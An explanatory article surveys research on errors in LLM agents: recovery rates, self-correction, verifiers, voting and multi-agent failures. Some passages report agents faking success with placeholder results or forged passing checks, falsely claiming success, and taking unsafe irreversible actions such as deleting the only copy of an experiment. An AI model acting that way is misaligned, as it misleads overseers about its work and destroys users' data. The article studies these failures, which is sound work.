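*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) studies agents that search for sources and write up answers. Annotators found at least one error in 36.9 per cent of successful runs and 97.3 per cent of failed ones. At these rates, if 20 per cent of all runs succeed, 9 per cent of runs with an error still succeed. If 80 per cent of all runs succeed, the figure is 60 per cent. A study of failed runs alone can't distinguish these cases, because it measures neither the overall success rate nor how often successful runs contain errors.

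Zhao and colleagues did read successful runs, 610 of them, and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71 per cent. If we assume that every failed run also contained an error, about 27 per cent of the runs with errors succeeded. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs, some of them free of mistakes, and found that 30.5 per cent of the runs with at least one mistake still succeeded. The two studies aren't fully independent, because both took many runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer.

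Recovery rates differed greatly between types of work. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents still solved 72 per cent of the software tasks after a first mistake, but only 19 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks. In software work, agents did not catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76 per cent of cases, but a failing test often exposed it. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less help in finding a fix. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. It may also arise partly because the software tasks were easier. In the part of the data released as a benchmark, about half of the software runs succeeded, compared with a quarter of the terminal runs.

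In 38.5 per cent of all runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. When nothing visibly broke, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven. These figures come from language-model judges that read the agent's written reasoning, and Rahman and colleagues call the results on recovery and self-detection "directional" because the samples are smaller. The idea of a single first mistake doesn't fit every run, since they found a gradual decline with no turning point in about 43 per cent of failed runs.

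They also measured how mistakes cluster, using step labels checked by people. In software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Errors were therefore 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step, a far larger difference than inserting failed actions produced in a controlled test. This is partly because difficult work can produce several mistakes in a row and one mistake can extend over several steps.

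By the same figures, most streaks of wrong steps are short. If the chance of another wrong step stays constant, a streak lasts 1.7 steps on average in software work and 2.4 in terminal work. The agent then returns to steps that look correct on their own but may still depend on the earlier mistake. In 84.1 per cent of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct.

The difference between runs that recover and runs that don't is harder to establish. Zhao and colleagues found error signals in about three quarters of both successful and failed runs. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92 per cent of the successes and 37 per cent of the failures. But the researchers counted responses in failed runs only up to lock-in, which typically came before the first visible sign. The failed agents therefore had less time to respond, so the true difference is probably smaller.

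Hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, so a long run is not in itself a sign that errors have accumulated. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 9,374 coding runs and found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 per cent. When they compared runs on the same task, failed runs were shorter. The agents that succeeded more often spent more effort on reading the relevant code and validating their changes.

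An agent can pass a benchmark without repairing its mistakes, because the tests may not cover the damage. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, 75 per cent of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark had scored as solved. In one run that passed, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

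## Self-review and external checks

An agent that wrongly believes Microsoft owns Instagram will keep comparing the wrong companies until something contradicts that belief. In most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues read, the record already contained contradicting evidence, but no agent used it properly. Some designs ask the same model to review its work, which adds no new evidence. Others check the work by running a program, using a formal verifier, or taking a vote among independent attempts.

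### Asking the model to look again

The simplest check is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again with the review in the context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

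| Test and model | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Reviews that stop once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Earlier studies reported large gains because, as in the last column, they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a review could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and if GPT-3.5 had guessed twice among the remaining options whenever it was wrong, it would have reached about 88 per cent, close to the 89.7 in the table.

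Some other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task, the review instructions stated requirements that the first prompt had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and the revised ones 75.1.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, found no earlier work in which self-correction succeeded on general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning, or when the task was unusually well suited to it.

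### Why a decent reviewer can lower the score

A review can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate,

where *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4 per cent of its right ones. It still lost 1.1 points, because it had been right 89 per cent of the time and had far more answers to spoil than to fix. At 90 per cent accuracy, the recovery rate has to be nine times the harm rate just to break even. False alarms had the same effect in the repair formula, and agents are especially exposed to it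 because they get most individual steps right.

Zhang tested 29 open models in 2026. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Revision helped most when initial accuracy was low. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent on GSM8K, although revision made 19 per cent of its correct answers wrong.

### What thinking models changed

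Thinking models review their work without being separately asked to. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of outputs from Qwen3 and 73 per cent from DeepSeek's reasoning models. The rate for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families was 1 to 2 per cent. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with self-correction in 21 to 55 per cent of responses from thinking models and 3 to 15 per cent from comparison models.

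It is less clear how many errors these built-in reviews fix. *First Try Matters* (2025) split reasoning traces into successive candidate answers and found that usually under 2 per cent of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The share is low partly because many reflections follow an answer that was already right. But according to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer.

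Other studies offer some evidence that models can correct their own errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), even models without reasoning training recovered from errors that researchers inserted into their reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that prompting for fuller reflection corrected 69.3 per cent of cases in which self-correction had failed, though some of those cases might have been corrected on any further attempt.

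Training can help a model correct more of its wrong answers and change fewer right ones to wrong. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that raised the share of wrong answers a model corrected on a mathematics test from 9.5 to 14.5 per cent. Changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent, which accounted for most of the improvement. After training, the model's second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than its first.

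A further review helps most when the model can check the answer against stated conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula hold. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The paper also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which a model has no such way to check its answer.

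| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, after review | Exam, first answer | Exam, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

On SAT, the review changed at most 2.1 per cent of answers from right to wrong. The exam scores also rose, though for three of the five models the rise could be due to chance. So many first answers on the exam were wrong that the review had few right ones to change. Stav and colleagues did not compare the review with a fresh second attempt, so part of the gain may come from trying twice.

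Self-review can cause further problems on long tasks. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. The Gemma models did better at first, but they filled their context sooner and their performance collapsed.

### Why the reviewer repeats the error

A model's answer depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. When the same model reviews a wrong answer using the same prompt, it draws on the same two sources, and the wrong answer now looks like part of the evidence. If the model learned in training that Microsoft owns Instagram, it relies on the same false belief when asked whether it is sure. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) therefore describes revision without new information as generating the answer again.

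In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science problems, five models without extended thinking reviewed their own answers. The reviews improved 233 answers and made 342 worse, usually because the model found a fault that did not exist. Of the answers that stayed wrong, the models left 56 per cent unchanged.

Sometimes a model could correct an error but does not, because the error appears in its own words. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Told by a user that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explained that the answer was 2. When the same sentence stood in its own reply, it simply ended its turn. Tsui measures the gap as

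blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

On average, the 14 models tested recovered from their own errors about 65 per cent less often than from the user's, a gap called the blind spot. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors recovers from 28 per cent of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the gap by 89 per cent. Thinking models produce such words unprompted, which may be one reason they recover more often.

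Presenting a model's mistakes as the user's does not solve the whole problem, though. When Tsui did this with mistakes that models had made naturally, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of them. The inserted errors were easy for a model to detect, whereas natural errors tend to occur where the model's knowledge or reasoning is weak.

Reviewing in a fresh context also leaves much of a model's bias towards its own answers in place. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as judges of wrong answers to questions about medical images, hiding which model had written each answer. For every judge, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. At those ratios, a judge that accepted 30 per cent of other models' wrong answers would accept 50 to 79 per cent of its own.

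Lu and colleagues found that review helps least when a model checks its own work, somewhat more when the reviewer is another model from the same family, and most when it comes from a different family. They measured the benefit by verifier gain, the accuracy of the solutions a reviewer accepts minus the accuracy of all the solutions. The strength of the model being reviewed also matters. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found it easiest to spot errors made by the weakest of the three.

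Different models still make some of the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models which found that, when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) formalises how shared blind spots limit what repeated checks can achieve. If a checker misses 10 per cent of errors, three independent checks would let through 0.1 per cent. But if half of the missed errors are ones that no checker of this kind can catch, three checks would let through 5 per cent, and so would a hundred.

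### Feedback from the world

Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) adds an outside signal to self-review. The agent attempts the task, and an evaluator reports whether it succeeded. After a failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the harness adds to the context for the next attempt.

Much of the improvement comes from the signal about whether an answer is correct. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 HotpotQA questions, without letting the model search. When the harness used the answer key to stop the review once an answer was correct, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49 to 59 per cent. Without the key, its accuracy stayed at 49 per cent after one review and fell to 43 per cent after two.

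A programming agent can check its work without knowing the answer by running the code. In Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests and revise its program until they passed. This raised GPT-4's success from 80 to 91 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80 to 77 per cent on MBPP, a similar set. The difference came largely from the tests. Programs that passed the model's own tests were still wrong 1.4 per cent of the time on HumanEval and 16.3 per cent of the time on MBPP, and the model stopped revising once its tests passed, so those errors remained.

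Compilers and existing test suites are better signals because the agent did not write them. A compiler error also gives a line number, which locates the fault. This feedback probably helped the software agents in the study by Rahman and colleagues to recover.

Even independent tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Chen and colleagues conclude that weak tests or leaked solutions account for a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench. Tests can also reject correct code, as OpenAI found when it audited the benchmark, and an agent that relies on such a test may break a working program to pass it.

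Outside programming, agents often have no external signal of whether their work is good. No test can show within seconds whether a market analysis is sound or a research idea is worth pursuing. Rahman and colleagues found that agents faked success, for instance by writing placeholder results or forging a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic checks.

### Formal verifiers and the LLM-Modulo loop

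A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid solution. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built a planning method around such verifiers in 2024 and called it LLM-Modulo. They argued that language models cannot plan reliably alone but are good at proposing plans. The loop has five steps:

1. The language model writes a complete candidate plan.
2. The system converts the plan into the form that each verifier reads.
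3. The verifiers test it. One may simulate the plan action by action, checking that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the last one reaches the goal. Others may check the budget or the timetable.
4. If every verifier accepts, the system returns the plan. If not, a controller collects the faults, such as "action 4 lifts block B while block C is on top of it", and adds them to the prompt.
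5. The model writes another plan, and the loop repeats until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

Any plan the system outputs is correct under the rules the verifiers apply. So when the system fails, it returns no plan instead of a wrong one, which is much safer for whoever has to act on it.

PlanBench, a benchmark from the same research group, includes problems from the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent of them without feedback and 82 per cent with up to 15 rounds of feedback from a verifier. If each new plan had an independent 35 per cent chance of success, GPT-4 would have solved 99.8 per cent within 15 rounds, so it evidently kept failing on the same problems. When the actions were given meaningless names, it solved only about 10 per cent even with feedback. A verifier's feedback helps only if the model can eventually produce a correct plan.

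Thinking models soon overtook these scores. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones without a verifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro later rivalled specialised planning programs in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, but it still failed on about a third of the tasks, and a user without the validation program could not have told which plans were valid.

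TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether language models can plan trips of several days within a budget and other constraints. GPT-4 met every constraint in 0.6 per cent of the tasks when it also had to gather the information. With the information supplied, the LLM-Modulo loop raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 4.4 to about 20 per cent. The same year, Yilun Hao and colleagues reached 93.9 per cent by having the model translate each request into formal constraints and a solver search for a plan.

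When a planning program does the solving, the weak point becomes the model's translation of the problem into code. In *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models*, Babu, Schillinger and Asfour (2025) had models write a problem's rules, starting state and goal as code for a planning program, and returned errors to the models for repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved at least 95 per cent of the problems in each of seven domains, while GPT-4o mini solved none in four of them. The planning program proves only that a plan fits the description it receives, so if the description omits a rule, the plan can pass every check and still fail in practice.

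### A million steps with a vote on each

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between repeated attempts in place of a verifier. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

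Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained a written strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The prompt left out all earlier history, so past mistakes in reasoning could not influence the model.

The harness sampled answers until one had *k* more votes than any other. To see why this works, suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and, as a worst case, all wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move *k* ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones. When the votes are independent, we can multiply their probabilities, which gives *p*^(*w*+*k*) (1 − *p*)^*w*. Now reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong move *k* ahead, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. Every winning sequence pairs with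 one losing sequence in this way, so the totals have the same ratio, and

P(right move wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the chance of choosing the wrong move is about one in a million. The table gives the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
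| 99% | 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by *p*/(1 − *p*), so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes per move, or just over three for an accurate model when *k* = 3. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended thinking, because it was the cheapest commercial option for the required reliability. With *k* = 3, it finished the puzzle without an error.

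Splitting the task into single moves matters as much as the vote. If each call produced 100 moves at 99 per cent accuracy per move, only 37 per cent of the answers would be fully correct, and the wrong ones would differ in many ways. The expected cost of the model calls needed to reach a safe lead in the vote rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The derivation fails if the model repeatedly gets the same step wrong. A move that the model gets right 40 per cent of the time is right only 23 per cent of the time after a vote with *k* = 3, and one such move in a million would probably ruin the run. In two passes over 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong twice, which suggested that errors were nearly independent. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced repeated errors by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or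 longer than 750 tokens, since the error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to about one in ten for answers that long.

Sinha and colleagues tested voting on their running-sum task. At each turn, they sampled many direct answers from Gemma 3 12B, using as many tokens in total as the model would have used to reason step by step, and took the majority answer. Voting helped only marginally, and far less than reasoning did.

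Several differences probably explain the contrast. The Gemma votes were all based on the same growing history, so a wrong total that won one vote stayed in the context for every later one. The model also had to answer without working anything out, and most of its answers can then share the same mistake. The Hanoi votes started from a clean description, could include reasoning, and were right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Voting can make a reliable step more reliable, but it can't make up for a calculation that the model never performed.

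The Hanoi design suits few tasks. The puzzle has a known strategy, a position that fits in a few lines and one right move at each step, and a short program could solve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution and left open how to split other problems into such steps. On a research task, two good next steps may have nothing in common, so checking for exact agreement is of little use.

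### Finding the step that went wrong

Voting and tests check a result, but repairing a long run also requires finding where it went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best scores for identifying the exact step were 26.8 per cent on software runs and 32.3 per cent on terminal runs. Allowing an error of up to three steps either way raised the best scores to about 50 per cent.

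Judging whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but the models erred in opposite directions. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82 per cent of the failures, though about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 per cent of the failures.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs whose step labels people had checked. Most steps are correct, so a model could learn to approve every step. If the reward averaged the shares of correct and wrong steps identified, that model would still get 0.5. They multiplied the two shares instead, which gives it zero. Scout located first mistakes better than the leading models did.

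They used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Choice of run | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| One attempt, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4 | 76.8 |
| Several attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Several attempts, Scout chooses | 90.2 | 78.0 |

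The gain on Terminal-Bench is about seven tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench it is only 1.2 points over the best single agent, and it requires running each task several times. The experiment also doesn't test the most attractive use of such a model, stopping an agent at its first mistake, which Rahman and colleagues propose as a next step. False alarms would do more harm there than when the model only ranks finished runs.

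Choosing the best of several runs or testing the finished work comes too late to stop a run from deleting a database or sending a payment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, and agents took 97 per cent of them without acknowledging any risk. A harness can require a person's approval or make a backup before a destructive command, but it has to recognise the command first, and a simple keyword search missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions.

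## Whether several agents make fewer errors than one

Splitting a task among several agents does not by itself reduce errors, although developers often infer that it will. Suppose a task has 30 dependent steps, and an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time and never repairs a mistake. It finishes 74 per cent of such tasks. If three such agents take ten steps each, the task still has 30 steps and the success rate is the same.

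The team also has to pass work along. If each of its two handoffs succeeds 97 per cent of the time, it finishes 70 per cent of the tasks. To beat the single agent, it has to make each step more accurate or repair errors. Either a step accuracy of 99.5 per cent or a reviewer that catches half of the errors would raise its success rate to 81 per cent.

### What a team can gain and lose

Teams of agents have three plausible advantages. Separate contexts keep one agent's mistakes from influencing another's next step. Each agent can have instructions and tools suited to its role. A separate agent can also review the work, although a reviewer with the same model and information misses many of the errors that the first agent missed.

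The main risk is that an agent usually accepts another agent's conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such cases in which agents had to settle on a probability. In one, the later agents in a chain gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In the other, the agents criticised each other's estimates, and a correct minority view disappeared.

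An agent can also improve the work it receives from another agent. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish three outcomes: the receiving agent passes an error on, corrects it, or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Whether a team makes fewer errors than one agent depends on how often each outcome occurs, which only experiments can measure.

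### The Google and MIT comparison

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, compared one agent with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks with the same prompts and tools. The designs were:

- A single agent works in one loop of up to ten iterations.
- Three independent agents work separately, and the harness joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
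- A lead agent divides the work among three others, then checks and combines their results, for up to five rounds.
- Three agents debate for three rounds and reach a consensus.
- A hybrid adds some direct messages between workers to the design with a lead agent.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Lead agent and workers |
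|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across many pages) | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Kim and colleagues highlight a relative gain of 80.8 per cent on Finance Agent, where the score rose from 34.9 to 63.1. Their largest relative loss was 70 per cent on PlanCraft, where the score fell from 56.8 to 17.0. Debate did slightly better than one agent on Workbench (66.4) and BrowseComp-Plus (34.7). The differences on the two programming tests are uncertain, because each used only 20 tasks.

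Task structure explains much of the contrast. In a financial question, one worker can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, one agent can craft a wall in three moves: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory.

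Kim and colleagues' budgets were less equal than they state. They say they matched the designs at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but they also report that the teams' token budgets were 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. The single agent also had at most ten iterations, while three workers with three iterations in each of five rounds could use 45. Some of the gain on Finance Agent may therefore come from extra searching. A fair test would give one agent 45 iterations, or several attempts and a judge. In Oota and colleagues' retry-matched comparison on SWE-bench, several attempts and a judge were enough to match a more elaborate design. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, since the teams lost despite their larger budgets.

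### The 17-fold amplification figure

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, debating agents 7.8 times, the hybrid 5.1 times and agents with a central coordinator 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because one agent failed 53.4 per cent of tasks on average, and a team that failed every task would have raised that rate by a factor of only 1.9.

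The actual ratios follow from the average success rates that Kim and colleagues list. Independent agents succeeded in 37.0 per cent of tasks and teams with a lead agent in 46.3 per cent, which gives

63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18 for independent agents, and 53.7 / 53.4 = 1.01 with a lead agent.

Those averages match only four of the six benchmarks. With all six, the ratios are about 1.14 and 1.03.

The larger figures come from an analysis of the tokens in the run records, which estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause. It is unclear what this estimate means for independent agents, which never communicate and for which Kim and colleagues count no coordination failures. The amplification factor also did not significantly predict success once their regression included the other measures (p = 0.658).

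Their classification of errors gives better evidence that a coordinator helps. The rate at which agents left out information they had already established was 24.1 per cent when they worked independently and 8.3 per cent under a lead agent. The coordination failure rate was 1.8 per cent with a lead agent and 12.4 per cent for the hybrid, whose agents had more channels to keep consistent.

### The classes of failure in teams

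*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds in three classes. The first version covered 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The later collection has more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The shares below are from a version with over 200 runs, as reported in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The examples follow the descriptions in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

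| Class | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | Ignoring the task's instructions, stepping outside a role, repeating steps, losing earlier conversation |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early, checking only part of the work, approving a wrong result |

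A single agent can make many of these mistakes too. ReAct agents repeat steps, and coding agents stop early and claim success. The shares come only from team runs, so they can't show whether one agent would have failed less often.

Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault was in an agent's goals, plans or evidence in 71 runs, and in messages, delegation or handoffs in 11. Faulty communication started about one failure in nine, though communication between agents may have spread many of the other faults.

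How a team of agents fails depends on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private, as they might when they work for different people. These agents have no shared conversation to lose, but one may delegate a task and then never use the result.

Cemri and colleagues found that clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough to solve the problem. They argue that better models alone won't be enough either, since a badly organised group of capable people can fail too.

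### How far an error travels

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked unsupported claims through 500 chains of two or three agents. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and the questions covered ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. Jamshidi and colleagues split the answers into claims and scored each from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a language-model judge.

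Despite the paper's title, the average hallucination score in three-agent chains fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. From one agent to the next, 54.6 per cent of the tracked claims were corrections or weaker versions of an unsupported claim, and 7.3 per cent got worse. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Deletions and overcorrections made up 15.2 per cent of the changes, and an agent that deletes a doubtful claim lowers its hallucination score without adding anything true.

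Part of the improvement also comes from the choice of models. In the main runs, each model's average equals the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek second and Llama last. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, the final score was 0.263 to 0.271 with Llama last and 0.326 to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first, so its score improved by less than 0.1 after it read two other answers. One model that repeatedly revised its own answer reached 0.371, though that comparison didn't match the number of calls.

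In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave agents false input. They tested three Qwen models with 9 to 122 billion parameters and six team designs, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely. In the main tests, which used HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the same false input, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did.

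Teams therefore contained a local error fairly well but had little defence against a shared one. Agents with separate contexts aren't independent if they all read the same faulty document. The effect of shared false input also depended on the team's design. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it cut accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent in the mesh, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a design with rounds of feedback.

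Yu and colleagues also predicted how far errors would spread. They ran each question with and without the false input, measured how much each agent's input and output changed, and fitted the relation between the two. In the simplest case, a chain in which agent *i* multiplies the change by *m*ᵢ, the final change is

*y* = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ × *z*,

where *z* is the size of the original change. Three agents that each halve an error leave an eighth of it, while three that each enlarge it by 20 per cent leave 1.7 times as much. The full method uses matrices for several types of error and adds up all the paths through the team. Its predictions of which conditions spread errors most had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements. A formula that ignored the team's structure reached 0.47.

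Neither study shows whether teams perform better than single agents. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, each single-agent baseline made one model call, while the teams made several.

### Whether better models need teams less

Kim and colleagues report that teams stop helping once a single agent completes about 45 per cent of the tasks. They derive this threshold from a regression in which the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises. SWE-bench is consistent with it, since one agent completed 52.2 per cent of the tasks and every team did worse. Workbench is an exception, because debate helped slightly even though one agent completed 62.9 per cent.

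The statistical support is also weaker than the paper's summary implies. The term for the shrinking benefit is no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The single agent's score remains significant, but that shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams.

Kim and colleagues then tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

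| Model | One agent | Best of four team designs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 48 |

All three models had the same score on a general index of ability, higher than any model in the main study. The two Gemini models nevertheless gained 14 points from a team, far more than the average gain in the main study. The team's advantage seems to depend on how well a model does the particular task alone, and a generally stronger model can still gain. However, picking the best of four designs after seeing the results favours the teams, and GPT-5.2's three-point gain could be chance. The regression also predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, but it was not the best for any of them.

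Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mingyan Gao and colleagues that found a clearer decline in the advantage of teams, with strong single models often beating them. The models in both studies are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the size of any remaining advantage is uncertain.

### More agents or an independent check

Comparing the independent agents with the workers under a lead agent partly tests the effect of checking, since both designs had three agents doing the work. The team with a lead agent scored higher on five of the six benchmarks, but some of the difference may come from dividing the work and taking more turns rather than from checking. Without a lead agent, the extra agents lowered the score on four benchmarks and barely changed it on Terminal-Bench.

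Finance Agent is the exception. Three agents that did not communicate scored about 20 points higher than one agent, and the best team scored 28 points higher. More agents can help when a question needs several separate searches, although one agent with a larger budget might have done those searches too.

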